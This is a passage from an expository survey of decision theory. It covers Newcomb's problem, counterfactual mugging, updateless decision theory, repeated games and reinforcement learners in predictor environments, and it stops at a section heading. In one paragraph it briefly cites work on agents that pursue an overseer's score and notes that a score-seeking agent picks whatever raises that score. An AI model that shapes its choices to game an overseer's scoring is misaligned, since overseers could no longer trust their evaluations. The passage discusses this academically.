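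Neal thinks a prisoner's dilemma between similar people resembles the impersonal problem. If Alice and Sue are embezzlers of the same type, Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts the choice of any other embezzler of that type. If people from one population meet at random, defectors do better on average than cooperators. Cooperators can do better only if there are several groups and people tend to meet members of their own group.

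Suppose, for example, that there are two equally large groups, one with 90 per cent cooperators and the other with 10 per cent, and that people play only within their group. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the scores are:

| | Mostly cooperators | Mostly defectors | Average over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 |
| Defectors | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.72 |

Defectors do better in each group but worse overall, because most of them are in the group where few people cooperate. Neal says people cannot choose which group they belong to, so they should defect. He thinks any discomfort about this is moral and comes from the assumption that the players care only about themselves.

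He makes a similar point about voting. Suppose a selfish voter supports the liberal candidate. She is tolerant, which tends to make people liberal, and conscientious, which tends to make them conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Most conscientious people support the conservative candidate, so her voting would be evidence of more votes for that candidate, and under EDT she should stay at home. She may also have reason to stay at home under CDT, but only because one vote is so unlikely to change the result.

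These cases are a strong argument against treating every correlation between similar people as a reason to cooperate. FDT may even give the same answer as Neal in some of them. A predictor who uses only statistics about spaghetti and bowling does not seem to be modelling anyone's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would have little reason to leave the $1,000.

But the argument does not extend easily to exact copies. Sue may predict Mary as well as she predicts Alice, whereas an exact copy of Alice would predict Alice better than it predicted Mary. Neal limits his conclusions to human beings, and says it isn't clear that AI systems, which are easy to duplicate, should decide the same way.

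Neal thinks that nearly perfect predictions of people would require simulating their thoughts, and that CDT then recommends taking one box because the player can't tell whether they are real or simulated. If they are real, taking one box costs them $1,000. If they are simulated, it causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000 for the real player. If the two possibilities are equally likely, U is $499,500 higher for taking one box, provided the simulation cares what happens to the real player.

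The same reasoning can make a causalist cooperate with a copy. If a program is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and cares only about the original's score, U is 1.5 − p higher for cooperating than for defecting. In the usual dilemma, however, each player cares only about its own score, so not knowing which one it is makes no difference. CDT therefore still predictably leads to a worse result for both players in the one-shot dilemma between selfish exact copies.

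### Bets on the past

A choice can also be correlated with the past through the laws of nature. In Ahmed's Betting on the Past, a person must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past state of the world determined that they would take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second wins $1 or loses $10. If the laws are deterministic, anyone who takes the first bet loses $1 and anyone who takes the second wins $1. But the first bet is $9 better whether or not the proposition is true, and nobody can change the past, so CDT recommends the first. Someone who followed CDT a thousand times would lose $1,000.

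In 2022 Adam Elga, who describes himself as a causal decision theorist, turned Ahmed's idea into a proof. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* sets out the proof and tries to answer it. The proof uses two problems, both involving a person who is very confident that a certain deterministic theory is true. In the first, they win a prize for raising their hand if the theory is true, or for keeping it down if the theory is false, so it seems they should raise it. The second is a Newcomb problem, in which they receive a large sum if the distant past was such that, according to the theory, they would raise their hand now. They also get a small bonus for keeping it down, so CDT tells them to keep it down.

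Elga shows that these two choices cannot both maximise expected value if the person uses the same probabilities in both problems and gives no weight to combinations that the theory rules out. Write "up" and "down" for the suppositions that they raise their hand or keep it down, and call the past "favourable" if it is the kind that brings the large sum. The first choice requires the theory to be more probable given "up" than its falsehood is given "down". For even a tiny bonus to justify the second choice, a favourable past must be no more probable given "up" than given "down". Then:

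P(theory true, given up) ≤ P(favourable past, given up) ≤ P(favourable past, given down) ≤ P(theory false, given down)

The first and last steps hold because the theory allows a raised hand only after a favourable past and a lowered hand only after an unfavourable one. The result contradicts what the first choice required.

Fusco replies that the person need not use the same probabilities in both problems. On versions of CDT where people revise their probabilities as they deliberate, the prizes affect what they expect to do, and therefore what they should believe about the past. They should think that the past probably led to whichever option they are leaning towards, whether that is raising their hand or keeping it down. Elga's chain of inequalities combines probabilities from two states of mind that the person is never in at once.

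This may make the two choices consistent, but only for causalists who accept that kind of revision. It doesn't recover the dollar in Ahmed's case, where there is only one choice and the first bet looks $9 better however the person revises their beliefs about the past. The causalist can only say that the second bet would have lost them $10, because the past was not the kind that leads to taking it, and an evidentialist will answer that nobody who takes the second bet loses.

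## Counting only the branch one is in

Evidentialists do better than causalists in many of the problems that trouble causalists. In another group of problems, both earn less than they could because they take account of what they have observed and then compare only the outcomes that are still possible. An agent who has seen a coin land tails is on the tails *branch* of the decision tree and no longer considers the heads branch. Critics argue that agents who reason this way give up money on average.

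### A hundred dollars on tails

The best-known example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks a person for $100. On heads, Omega gives the person $10,000 only if they would have paid the $100 on tails. The person hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and will never meet Omega again.

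Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who would refuse has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, the probability of heads is zero, so U and V are both −100 for paying and 0 for refusing. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend refusing, although, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, both would have recommended agreeing to pay before the toss. The person already knows how the coin landed, so, unlike in Newcomb's problem, their choice is not evidence about anything that matters to them.

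*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure but no superhuman predictor. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who only needs to be good at working out how she thinks. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own payoffs give him a reason to be honest. If Alice has a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it will probably cost her something. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so every high card will cost her $1 and she will lose 50 cents on average. If she never showed a card, Bob would always say one-half and she would lose only 25 cents.

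### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. She will take him to town only if she expects him to pay once they arrive. Suppose she predicts this correctly 99 per cent of the time, the fare is $1,000 and the hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000. When he reaches town he is already safe, so paying only makes him $1,000 poorer. CDT and EDT both tell him not to pay. Someone who follows either theory therefore gets a ride only 1 per cent of the time, which is worth $10,000 on average. Someone who would pay gets a ride 99 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average.

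*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* treats this as the same problem as Newcomb's with both boxes transparent. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take both boxes whatever they see average 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. People who leave the $1,000 whenever they see the million average 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. The difference is $979,010 in both problems.

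The problem needs careful wording, because a player could decide to take both boxes if the million is there and only one if it is missing. If the predictor filled the box whenever it expected one-boxing, any forecast of that player's choice would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the player would do on seeing a full box, and fill the box only if it predicts that the player would take that box alone.

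### What binding is worth

Someone who knew in advance about Omega could sign a contract to give a third party $1,000 if they refused to pay Omega. On tails, giving Omega the $100 would then be cheaper than refusing. The table shows the most that an agent following each theory would pay for such a contract. In the last two columns, the forecaster has already made the forecast and could foresee whether the agent would sign, but the agent has not yet learned how the coin landed, what is in the boxes or whether the driver will stop.

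| | CDT or EDT, before the forecast | CDT, after the forecast | EDT, after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | Nothing | $4,950 |
| Hitchhiker | $979,010 | Nothing | $979,010 |
| Transparent boxes | $979,010 | Nothing | $979,010 |

A causalist has reason to sign only before the forecast, as with the contract in Newcomb's problem. In counterfactual mugging, signing afterwards would give them a 50 per cent chance of having to pay $100, so they would turn down even a free contract. An evidentialist would still sign, because signing is evidence of a favourable forecast. But neither would sign once they knew how the coin had landed or could see the million.

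These cases therefore give no support to EDT over CDT. Gibbard and Harper used the transparent boxes to ask evidentialists their own question, "why ain'cha rich?" Meacham generalizes the complaint using Skyrms's idea of a *self-recommending* theory, one that ranks what its followers actually do among the best complete strategies they could have. EDT fails this test with transparent boxes, because always taking one box has a higher V than what evidentialists do, and CDT fails it in the story of Eve and the apple.

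### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a theory, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), that keeps every branch in the calculation. Dai describes it as a design for a computer program. The program starts with a list of ways the world might be, each with a weight that stays the same whatever input the program receives. When it receives an input, it estimates how each possible output would affect all these worlds, including any in which a predictor is working out what the program would do. It then gives the output with the best weighted total.

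McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of a later version, in which the program chooses a whole policy f that assigns an output to every possible input:

EU(f) = the sum, over all possible histories E, of P(E if the program follows f) × the value of E

The program finds the policy with the highest EU before it receives any input, and then follows it. In counterfactual mugging, paying on tails has an EU of 4,950 and refusing has an EU of 0, so it pays. It also pays the driver and leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million. It would not pay for a contract, because it would do all this without one. Unlike a resolute chooser, it need not have made a plan in advance, because it does what it would have planned if it had considered the problem beforehand.

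An updateless agent still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, a program predicts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. The policy that scores best on average gives red a probability of 5/10 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second, just as ordinary updating would. The two approaches agree because the score in one branch does not depend on what the program would have predicted in another. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) likewise says that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy. UDT differs from ordinary updating only when something in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

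MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent must make two changes to become updateless: choose a policy instead of an act, and stop conditioning on what it has observed. The first change alone does not help with the transparent boxes, because a player who compares policies after seeing the million still expects $1,001,000 from the policy of taking both boxes. CDT and EDT both have updateless versions, and functional decision theory is updateless too. A causalist can therefore get the million from the transparent boxes without treating acts as evidence. But updateless CDT, also called policy-CDT, gives up two-boxing in the original Newcomb problem as well.

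### Does the other branch still count?

A person facing Omega on tails knows there will be no $10,000, so giving up real money for the sake of something that did not happen seems strange. Schwarz takes this view of the transparent boxes, where taking both guarantees $1,000 more.

The averages are also less impressive if we count only people who had a choice to make. Omega asks for $100 only on the tails branch, where the refusers are always $100 richer than the payers. The payers are richer on average only because some of them were on the heads branch, where nobody had to decide anything.

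Defenders of paying answer that Omega responds to policies, so we should compare policies. Anyone who did not yet know how the coin had landed would want to be a payer, and being a payer requires paying when the time comes. A commenter on Nesov's post gives an everyday parallel. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on a lottery ticket for you. Only two tickets are left, and one of them will win $10,000. Bob picks the wrong one and asks you to repay him. Many people would feel that they owed him the money, even knowing that the ticket was worthless. But other commenters point out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the prize even if you would not have repaid him for a losing ticket.

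The two sides may be answering different questions. *Coherent Care* distinguishes decision theory as advice to an agent from decision theory as a guide to designing one. Soares and Fallenstein are concerned with design. Someone building an agent that might meet Omega should build one that pays, and a causalist can agree. That doesn't mean a person already facing Omega after the coin lands tails should pay. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests keeping the updateless recommendations but treating them as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory. On that view, a causalist could pay Omega as one might keep a promise, without changing how they calculate U.

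The other branch is harder to dismiss in a symmetrical version of the problem that has been discussed online. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the person would also have paid on the other result. Whichever way the coin lands, someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 and someone who always refuses ends up with nothing. A causalist refuses, because paying on heads cannot change what they would have done on tails. An evidentialist will probably pay, since paying on heads is good evidence that they would have paid on tails. This is much like the prisoner's dilemma between twins, except that the other twin is the person one would have been if the coin had landed the other way. In this version the causalist's shortfall is certain, and EDT can avoid it.

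### A fresh coin or the same one

Suppose Omega plays the original game 1,000 times, with a fresh coin each time, and works out the person's response separately in each round. Payers can expect to gain about $4.95 million in total. After only ten rounds, they are behind only if all ten tosses were tails, which happens about once in a thousand times. Refusers miss a large gain but lose nothing, so this is the mildest of the objections to CDT, and it applies equally to EDT.

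*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) considers a different kind of repetition, in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, always because the same coin toss landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 for every week in which the person would have paid on tails. Paying is still worth $4,950 a week by the probabilities the person had before the toss. An updateless agent that sees tails therefore pays every week forever and never receives anything in return. After ten years it has paid about $52,000.

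Long-run averages cannot justify paying here, though they might if a fresh coin were tossed each week. Someone who always pays averages either a gain of $10,000 a week or a loss of $100 a week, and knows which after the first visit. The average gain is still $4,950 across many people who each have their own coin. Demski makes the case harder by replacing the coin with a binary digit of pi. If everyone faces the same digit and it has the wrong value, they all lose every week, and it is mathematically impossible for the digit to have had any other value. An agent that keeps using the probabilities it had before it knew the digit will still pay forever.

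Existing versions of UDT may not go that far. In a later comment on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post by cousin_it, Dai says that the version which chooses whole policies is not updateless about logical facts, so it can treat the result of a calculation as settled. An agent using this version can lose money in Newcomb's problem if it has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons that the agent will simulate it, treat the forecast as settled and take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Dai considers it an open question how to be updateless about logic without causing other problems.

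### Updatelessness and learning

Demski's larger worry is that an updateless agent may never learn what kind of world it lives in. People who say that UDT pays Omega assume that the agent's prior matches the problem description. A real agent would have started with a much broader prior and learned about Omega from experience, but under UDT, that experience may not guide its choices.

Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance to living on Earth and a 50 per cent chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards give R dollars to agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. That policy includes refusing to pay Omega on Earth. By the prior, paying Omega is worth 0.5 × 4,950 and refusing is worth 0.5 × R, so the agent refuses if R is above 4,950, however much evidence it has since gathered that it lives on Earth. If the prior probability of Lizard World were one in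 a million, a reward of about $5 billion would be enough to make the agent refuse. A prior broad enough for learning about an unfamiliar world is likely to include many possibilities like this, and the agent would keep acting on them even after it had strong evidence that they were false.

Demski therefore considers a requirement called Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent follows UDT with a prior updated on its observations up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. Suppose the delay is 52 weeks. The agent pays Omega whenever Omega uses a new coin, because it has not yet updated on the latest toss. If Omega keeps using the same coin, the agent pays for 52 weeks, loses $5,200 and then stops.

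Judged by the probabilities before the toss, stopping gives up $4,950 for every later week, so the agent would have wanted to bind itself to continue. Demski imagines a critic who says that UDT sacrifices money in one branch only when it has a good reason in another, and that an agent must trust its own prior. Demski replies that a reason that looks good by the prior is good only if the prior is good, and that an agent may be unsure which prior it should use. For example, the designers of an AI system might want it to act on human beliefs but be unable to say which of two priors represents those beliefs. If one would lead to catastrophe, they would want the system to find out which is right and drop the other, rather than give both equal weight forever.

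This seems a good reason to let some facts change the prior, but it does not determine which ones. Demski offers Eventual Learning mainly to show the problem, and does not firmly endorse it. An agent that immediately updates on everything also satisfies Eventual Learning, and that agent never pays Omega.

The "open-minded" approach comes from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), which considers agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of every relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior and re-evaluate its plan using the new prior. *Embedded Agency* identifies the same limitation in UDT, which makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation it might face.

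In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski makes a more definite proposal, which treats the choice of policy as a bargain among the hypotheses in the prior. A policy's gain under each hypothesis is how much better it does than simply updating would, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of these gains. An enormous reward under a far-fetched hypothesis such as Lizard World is then not enough to determine the agent's behaviour, because the policy must also bring gains under the other hypotheses.

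However, bargaining does not immediately explain why anyone should pay Omega. If the two parties are the agent in the heads branch and the agent in the tails branch, the one in tails loses $100 and gets nothing back, so has no reason to agree. In the symmetrical version, each gains $9,900, so both would accept. Demski suggests that paying in the ordinary case might be part of a larger bargain, but has not worked out the details.

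## Repeated rounds and agents that learn

A causalist who refuses to pay Omega may still take one box in a repeated Newcomb problem if each choice affects the next forecast. In the simplest case, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player took one box in the previous round, and leaves it empty if the player took both. Taking one box costs $1,000 now but causes a gain of $1,000,000 in the next round, which counts in U.

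### A predictor that copies the last choice

Let δ be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the player now, allowing for impatience and the chance that the game stops. Taking one box has the higher U if δ × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, that is, if δ is above 0.001. A causalist therefore takes both boxes only if they are almost sure that this round is the last, or care almost nothing about the next one.

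A known last round does not undo this. If there are ten rounds, a causalist takes both boxes in the tenth, because taking one has no future benefit. They still take one box in round nine, because doing so puts a million dollars in the opaque box in round ten, even if they then take both boxes. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so a causalist takes one box nine times and both boxes once. In many other games, a known last round removes the reason for good behaviour in every earlier round, because the reward for behaving well in round nine would have come in round ten and no longer does. Leaving out whatever was in the first opaque box, the causalist collects $9,001,000, someone who always takes one box collects $9,000,000, and someone who always takes both collects $10,000.

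An evidentialist does the same. Players who remember their last choice know what is in the box, so their present choice gives them no new evidence about it. The theories disagree only if the player has forgotten that choice, because the present choice is then evidence of the previous one. In the last round, a forgetful evidentialist takes one box and a forgetful causalist takes both.

A predictor that learns more slowly makes little difference. Suppose it fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last k rounds in which the player took one box. Taking one box now raises that probability by 1/k in each of the next k rounds, which is still worth $1,000,000 in total to a patient player. If only m rounds remain after this one, and m is less than k, the gain is m/k × $1,000,000. This exceeds the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes as long as m is above k/1,000. Even if the predictor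 averages over 5,000 rounds, a causalist takes both boxes only in about the last five.

A player can't tell from a good record of forecasts which kind of predictor they face, because a predictor that copies the player's last choice does very well with people who never change their minds. Someone who has taken one box a hundred times can find out by taking both once. If the predictor copies, they collect $1,001,000 and find the opaque box empty in the next round. If it foresees each choice, the opaque box is already empty when they take both.

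A causalist who plays only once may still have a reason to take one box if they care about what other participants receive. Neal's conditions for a true Newcomb problem exclude such players. Suppose a predictor learns from its records, and each one-boxer raises the chance of receiving $1 million by one in 10,000 for each of the next 50,000 people like them. Taking one box then adds a total of $5 million to those people's expected winnings, and a causalist who gives those winnings even a little weight will do it.

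### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

A known end affects the game differently when the opponent is a human with plans of their own. Suppose two causalists play with no fixed end and the same payoffs as in the dilemma between copies (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects). Each will cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5, then 1 in every later round, for a total worth of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, if δ ≥ 0.5.

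The threshold depends on how the other player responds. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Someone facing this strategy can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to cooperation. That gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperation is stable only if δ is at least two-thirds.

CDT allows cooperation above these thresholds but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, each does best by defecting too, however patient they are.

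If two causalists know which round is last, they defect in every round. Both defect in the last round whatever has happened before, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before it. Both therefore defect there too, and so on back to the first round. This argument works only if the other player is strategic. Against a program that always plays tit-for-tat, a causalist with two rounds left gets 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating and then defecting, but only 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting twice. The causalist therefore cooperates until the last round, just as they take one box until the last round against a copying predictor.

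The unraveling also requires each player to be nearly certain of how the other reasons. Suppose a causalist assigns probability q to the opponent playing tit-for-tat and the remaining probability to the opponent defecting in every round. With n rounds left, the causalist could start by cooperating, continue for as long as the opponent does, and defect in the last round. This beats defecting throughout if q is above 1/(2n − 1), which is one in three with two rounds left and one in nineteen with ten. A program can also learn about its opponent by experimenting. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes one that explores briefly, builds a model of the other player and chooses the moves with the best predicted future. It won a simulated tournament under various settings, and its purely selfish aims led to behaviour that the paper calls moral.

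Being predicted accurately in a single round resembles playing a repeated game in some ways. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that if other people can partly read an agent's plans, planning to defect damages the agent's reputation immediately, before anyone has acted. But *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) points out that a player who remembers one round can respond to their own last move as well as the opponent's, which allows more strategies than responding to a prediction does. The more important difference for a causalist is that defecting causes distrust in later rounds but doesn't cause a prediction that was made before the choice.

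The table assumes that players care about the future and remember earlier rounds.

| Repetition | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor copies the last choice | One box until a known last round | The same |
| The predictor examines the player afresh each round | Both boxes | One box |
| Dilemma between unrelated strategic players, no fixed end | Cooperation is stable if δ is at least 0.5 | The same |
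| Dilemma between exact copies, known number of rounds | Defect throughout | Cooperate throughout |

Causal and evidential decision theory still disagree in a repeated game when the player's present choice is evidence about something it does not affect, and only then can the game test one theory against the other. Repetition removes the disagreement when the forecast depends only on past choices that the player remembers.

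### Programs that learn by trial and error

An agent need not start with a decision theory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that have led to the highest rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) examined what such programs do when the rewards depend on a prediction of their own behaviour.

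In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x with which the program takes one box, but not what it will do in a given round. The opaque box contains 10 with probability x and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box therefore pays 10x on average, and taking both pays 10x + 5. The program's average over all rounds is x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5x. This average is highest, at 10, if the program always takes one box, and lowest, at 5, if it always takes both.

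The program ends up with the 5. When it takes one box 90 per cent of the time, one box averages 9 and both boxes average 14, so it takes both more often. When it takes one box only 10 per cent of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, but taking both still yields more. The same thing happens to a causalist deliberating about Gallow's small game. The predictor cannot foresee which rounds the program's random experiments will fall in, so they work like the randomised trial one would use to estimate U.

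Bell and colleagues prove that if a program's behaviour settles, it must settle on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the program takes has the highest average reward given that policy. The proof assumes that the program almost always takes the action it values most, keeps trying every action, and forms accurate estimates once its behaviour settles. In their Newcomb problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. A program that stops experimenting may keep taking only one box, but only because it never learns the reward for taking both.

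The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it foresees each action with fixed accuracy, and the program cannot choose at random without the predictor knowing the outcome, the program finds the box full more often when it one-boxes. With the usual payoffs and 90 per cent accuracy, the same learning method therefore leads it to one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that standard learning programs chose the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The correlation between action and prediction probably explains this result. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities without being able to foresee each pseudo-random choice.

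Their everyday example is a self-driving car. An experiment in which the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, without other drivers knowing which, would probably favour careful driving. But if a company sold many cars that always drove carefully, other drivers would learn to cut in front of them. Journeys would then take longer than the experiment suggested, because it didn't measure the effect of a reputation for careful driving. There are already reports of drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars.

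In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and this is also the best policy. But some programs cannot learn it. A common design takes the action that currently looks best and experiments with a small, shrinking probability. Such a program never gives the two cities equal probability in any round, so it keeps switching between them, and Death, who knows its current probabilities, is nearly always in the right one. A program that at first gives better-looking actions only somewhat higher probability can do much better. Bell and colleagues tested this design in a version where going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the program reliably learned it if its randomness decreased slowly enough.

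In other problems the best policy is not ratifiable and learning may never settle. One is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the program, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. Always playing rock leads to a draw every time, and no policy has a better average. But when the program mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, so the program learns that paper does better and switches to it, then switches to scissors for the same reason. In simulations the programs kept cycling, though Bell and colleagues have not proved that they must. They did prove that gradual learners cannot settle in another, specially constructed problem.

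These results don't show that a sensible learner must agree with CDT. A program could estimate a value for each policy instead of each action, and in the small Newcomb problem it would find that the average rises steadily with x. Bell and colleagues cite work by Max Albert and Ronald Heiner, and by Oesterheld, in which learners of this kind come to choose the policy with the highest V.

The source of the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to get a high score from an overseer. The paper distinguished the decision theory the agent uses to pursue the score from the one the overseer uses to calculate it. Suppose an overseer scores choices in Newcomb's problem by their V, without looking in the box. Taking one box then causes a higher score, so even a causalist agent that cares only about its score will take one box.

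### Judging rules by the rewards they bring

A different standard of good learning leads to one box. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions, and each time chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a certain reward for taking it. A rational agent must meet two requirements:

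- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One can build such an agent by holding an auction before every decision, in which the hypotheses bid play money for control of the choice. The winner pays the reward it promised and collects the reward the agent actually gets, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which ensures it further chances.

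Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the requirements with a simplified version of Adversarial Offer. A safe option always pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes the risky option always gets 0. An agent sure of choosing the safe option would still calculate a U of 1 for the risky one.

One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. This promise is always met, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent must expect at least 0.5. Since it may not overestimate, it must also receive at least 0.5 on average, which is possible only if it takes the safe option in almost every round. Buyers in the original Adversarial Offer who tracked how often each box was full could not learn from their records to take the safe option. This agent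 learns to do so because it counts only the rewards it receives.

Much of learning theory uses another standard, regret, which compares what the agent earned with what the best single option would have earned in the same rounds. An agent that takes the safe option in a fraction f of the rounds earns f/2 a round on average. In those same rounds, always taking the safe option would have paid 0.5 and always taking the risky one would have paid f. Regret is therefore lowest, at 0.25 a round, when f is one-half, but the agent then earns only 0.25. An agent that always takes the safe option earns 0.5 and has a regret of 0.5. Causalists compare options as regret does, within the same rounds, so anyone who chooses between these standards of learning is already taking a side on CDT.

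In Newcomb's problem, an agent that meets the two requirements learns to take one box, because a hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts the payoff one-boxers usually receive is accurate. This assumes that taking one box pays well whenever the agent does it, including in tests. The assumption fails in the version used by Bell and colleagues. If a program in that version nearly always takes both boxes and takes only one as an experiment, that box will probably be empty.

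When two of these agents play each other, they can settle on nearly any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these patterns include mutual cooperation, even though each agent cares only about the current round, and others barely better than mutual defection. Agents that minimise regret must end up defecting.

The requirements apply only in the long run, so an agent could take both of Newcomb's boxes for the first million rounds and still satisfy them. They also don't determine what someone should do in a choice they face only once. The theory is more useful for showing that an agent can learn to refuse offers like the seller's without working out what the untaken options would have paid.

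### Agents that count themselves as part of the world

Another way to avoid losses is to change what the agent treats as a cause. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* (2022) describes how an adversary can trick a causalist who holds the usual view that causes are physical processes ordered in time. The trick leads the agent to choose poorly in a bandit problem, where it has to discover the payoffs of its options. The paper proposes an axiom for deciding which way the arrows in a causal graph should point. CDT avoids the trap if it uses graphs that satisfy this axiom, and it also does better than CDT with the time-based view in several standard problems.

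The rule "hold fixed what the act cannot influence" means little without an account of influence. But a causalist who accepted that the present choice influences an earlier forecast would have to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and most causalists would regard that as giving up their position.

An ordinary learning agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also predicts its own actions, using hypotheses about a whole "universe" that includes the agent. Its own actions can therefore be evidence about what other agents will do. If it is unsure how programs like itself behave, learning that it cooperates makes it more confident that a similar program will cooperate. It therefore reasons as EDT recommends, and cooperates with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

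The main theorem of Meulemans and colleagues parallels a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer, cited in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian agents in an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Their proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Meulemans and colleagues similarly require their agents to give positive probability to the universe they are really in. The agents then approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with others'.

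The theorem's guarantee is subjective, meaning that the agents act well given their own beliefs, but they might still overestimate how alike they are. An agent that always cooperates never observes what happens when it defects, so experience cannot correct a mistaken belief that its copy would have defected too. Meulemans and colleagues also show that the grain-of-truth condition can hold for agents that consider every computable universe and favour simple ones. Two similar agents take less information to describe than two different ones, so such agents start out inclined to expect similarity. However, these idealised agents have more computing power than any real machine could have, and the construction is more a theoretical standard than a design.

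*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a working program. The program can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. In the paper's Newcomb problem, the transparent box contains $1, the opaque box contains $10 or nothing, and the predictor reads the program's policy with accuracy α. Always taking one box pays 10α on average and always taking both pays 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55 and both are better when it is below. The program made the better choice in each case.

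The program takes one box because it compares policies and treats the prediction as depending on the policy. Its caution explains little of this choice, since the worst-case version of CDT takes both boxes. The program had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

Their other experiments do show both the benefit and the drawback of caution. The program repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward more often but, in "risky" worlds, occasionally brought a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the cautious program's typical shortfall from the best possible policy was 9.6, compared with about 610 for an ordinary Bayesian program that wrongly thought only 1 per cent were risky. When only 1 per cent were risky, the cautious program fell short by 39.6 and a well-informed Bayesian one by 0.4. This gives some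 support to the worry that a causalist who planned for the worst everywhere, to guard against clever sellers, would do worse in ordinary life.

### Letting decision theories compete

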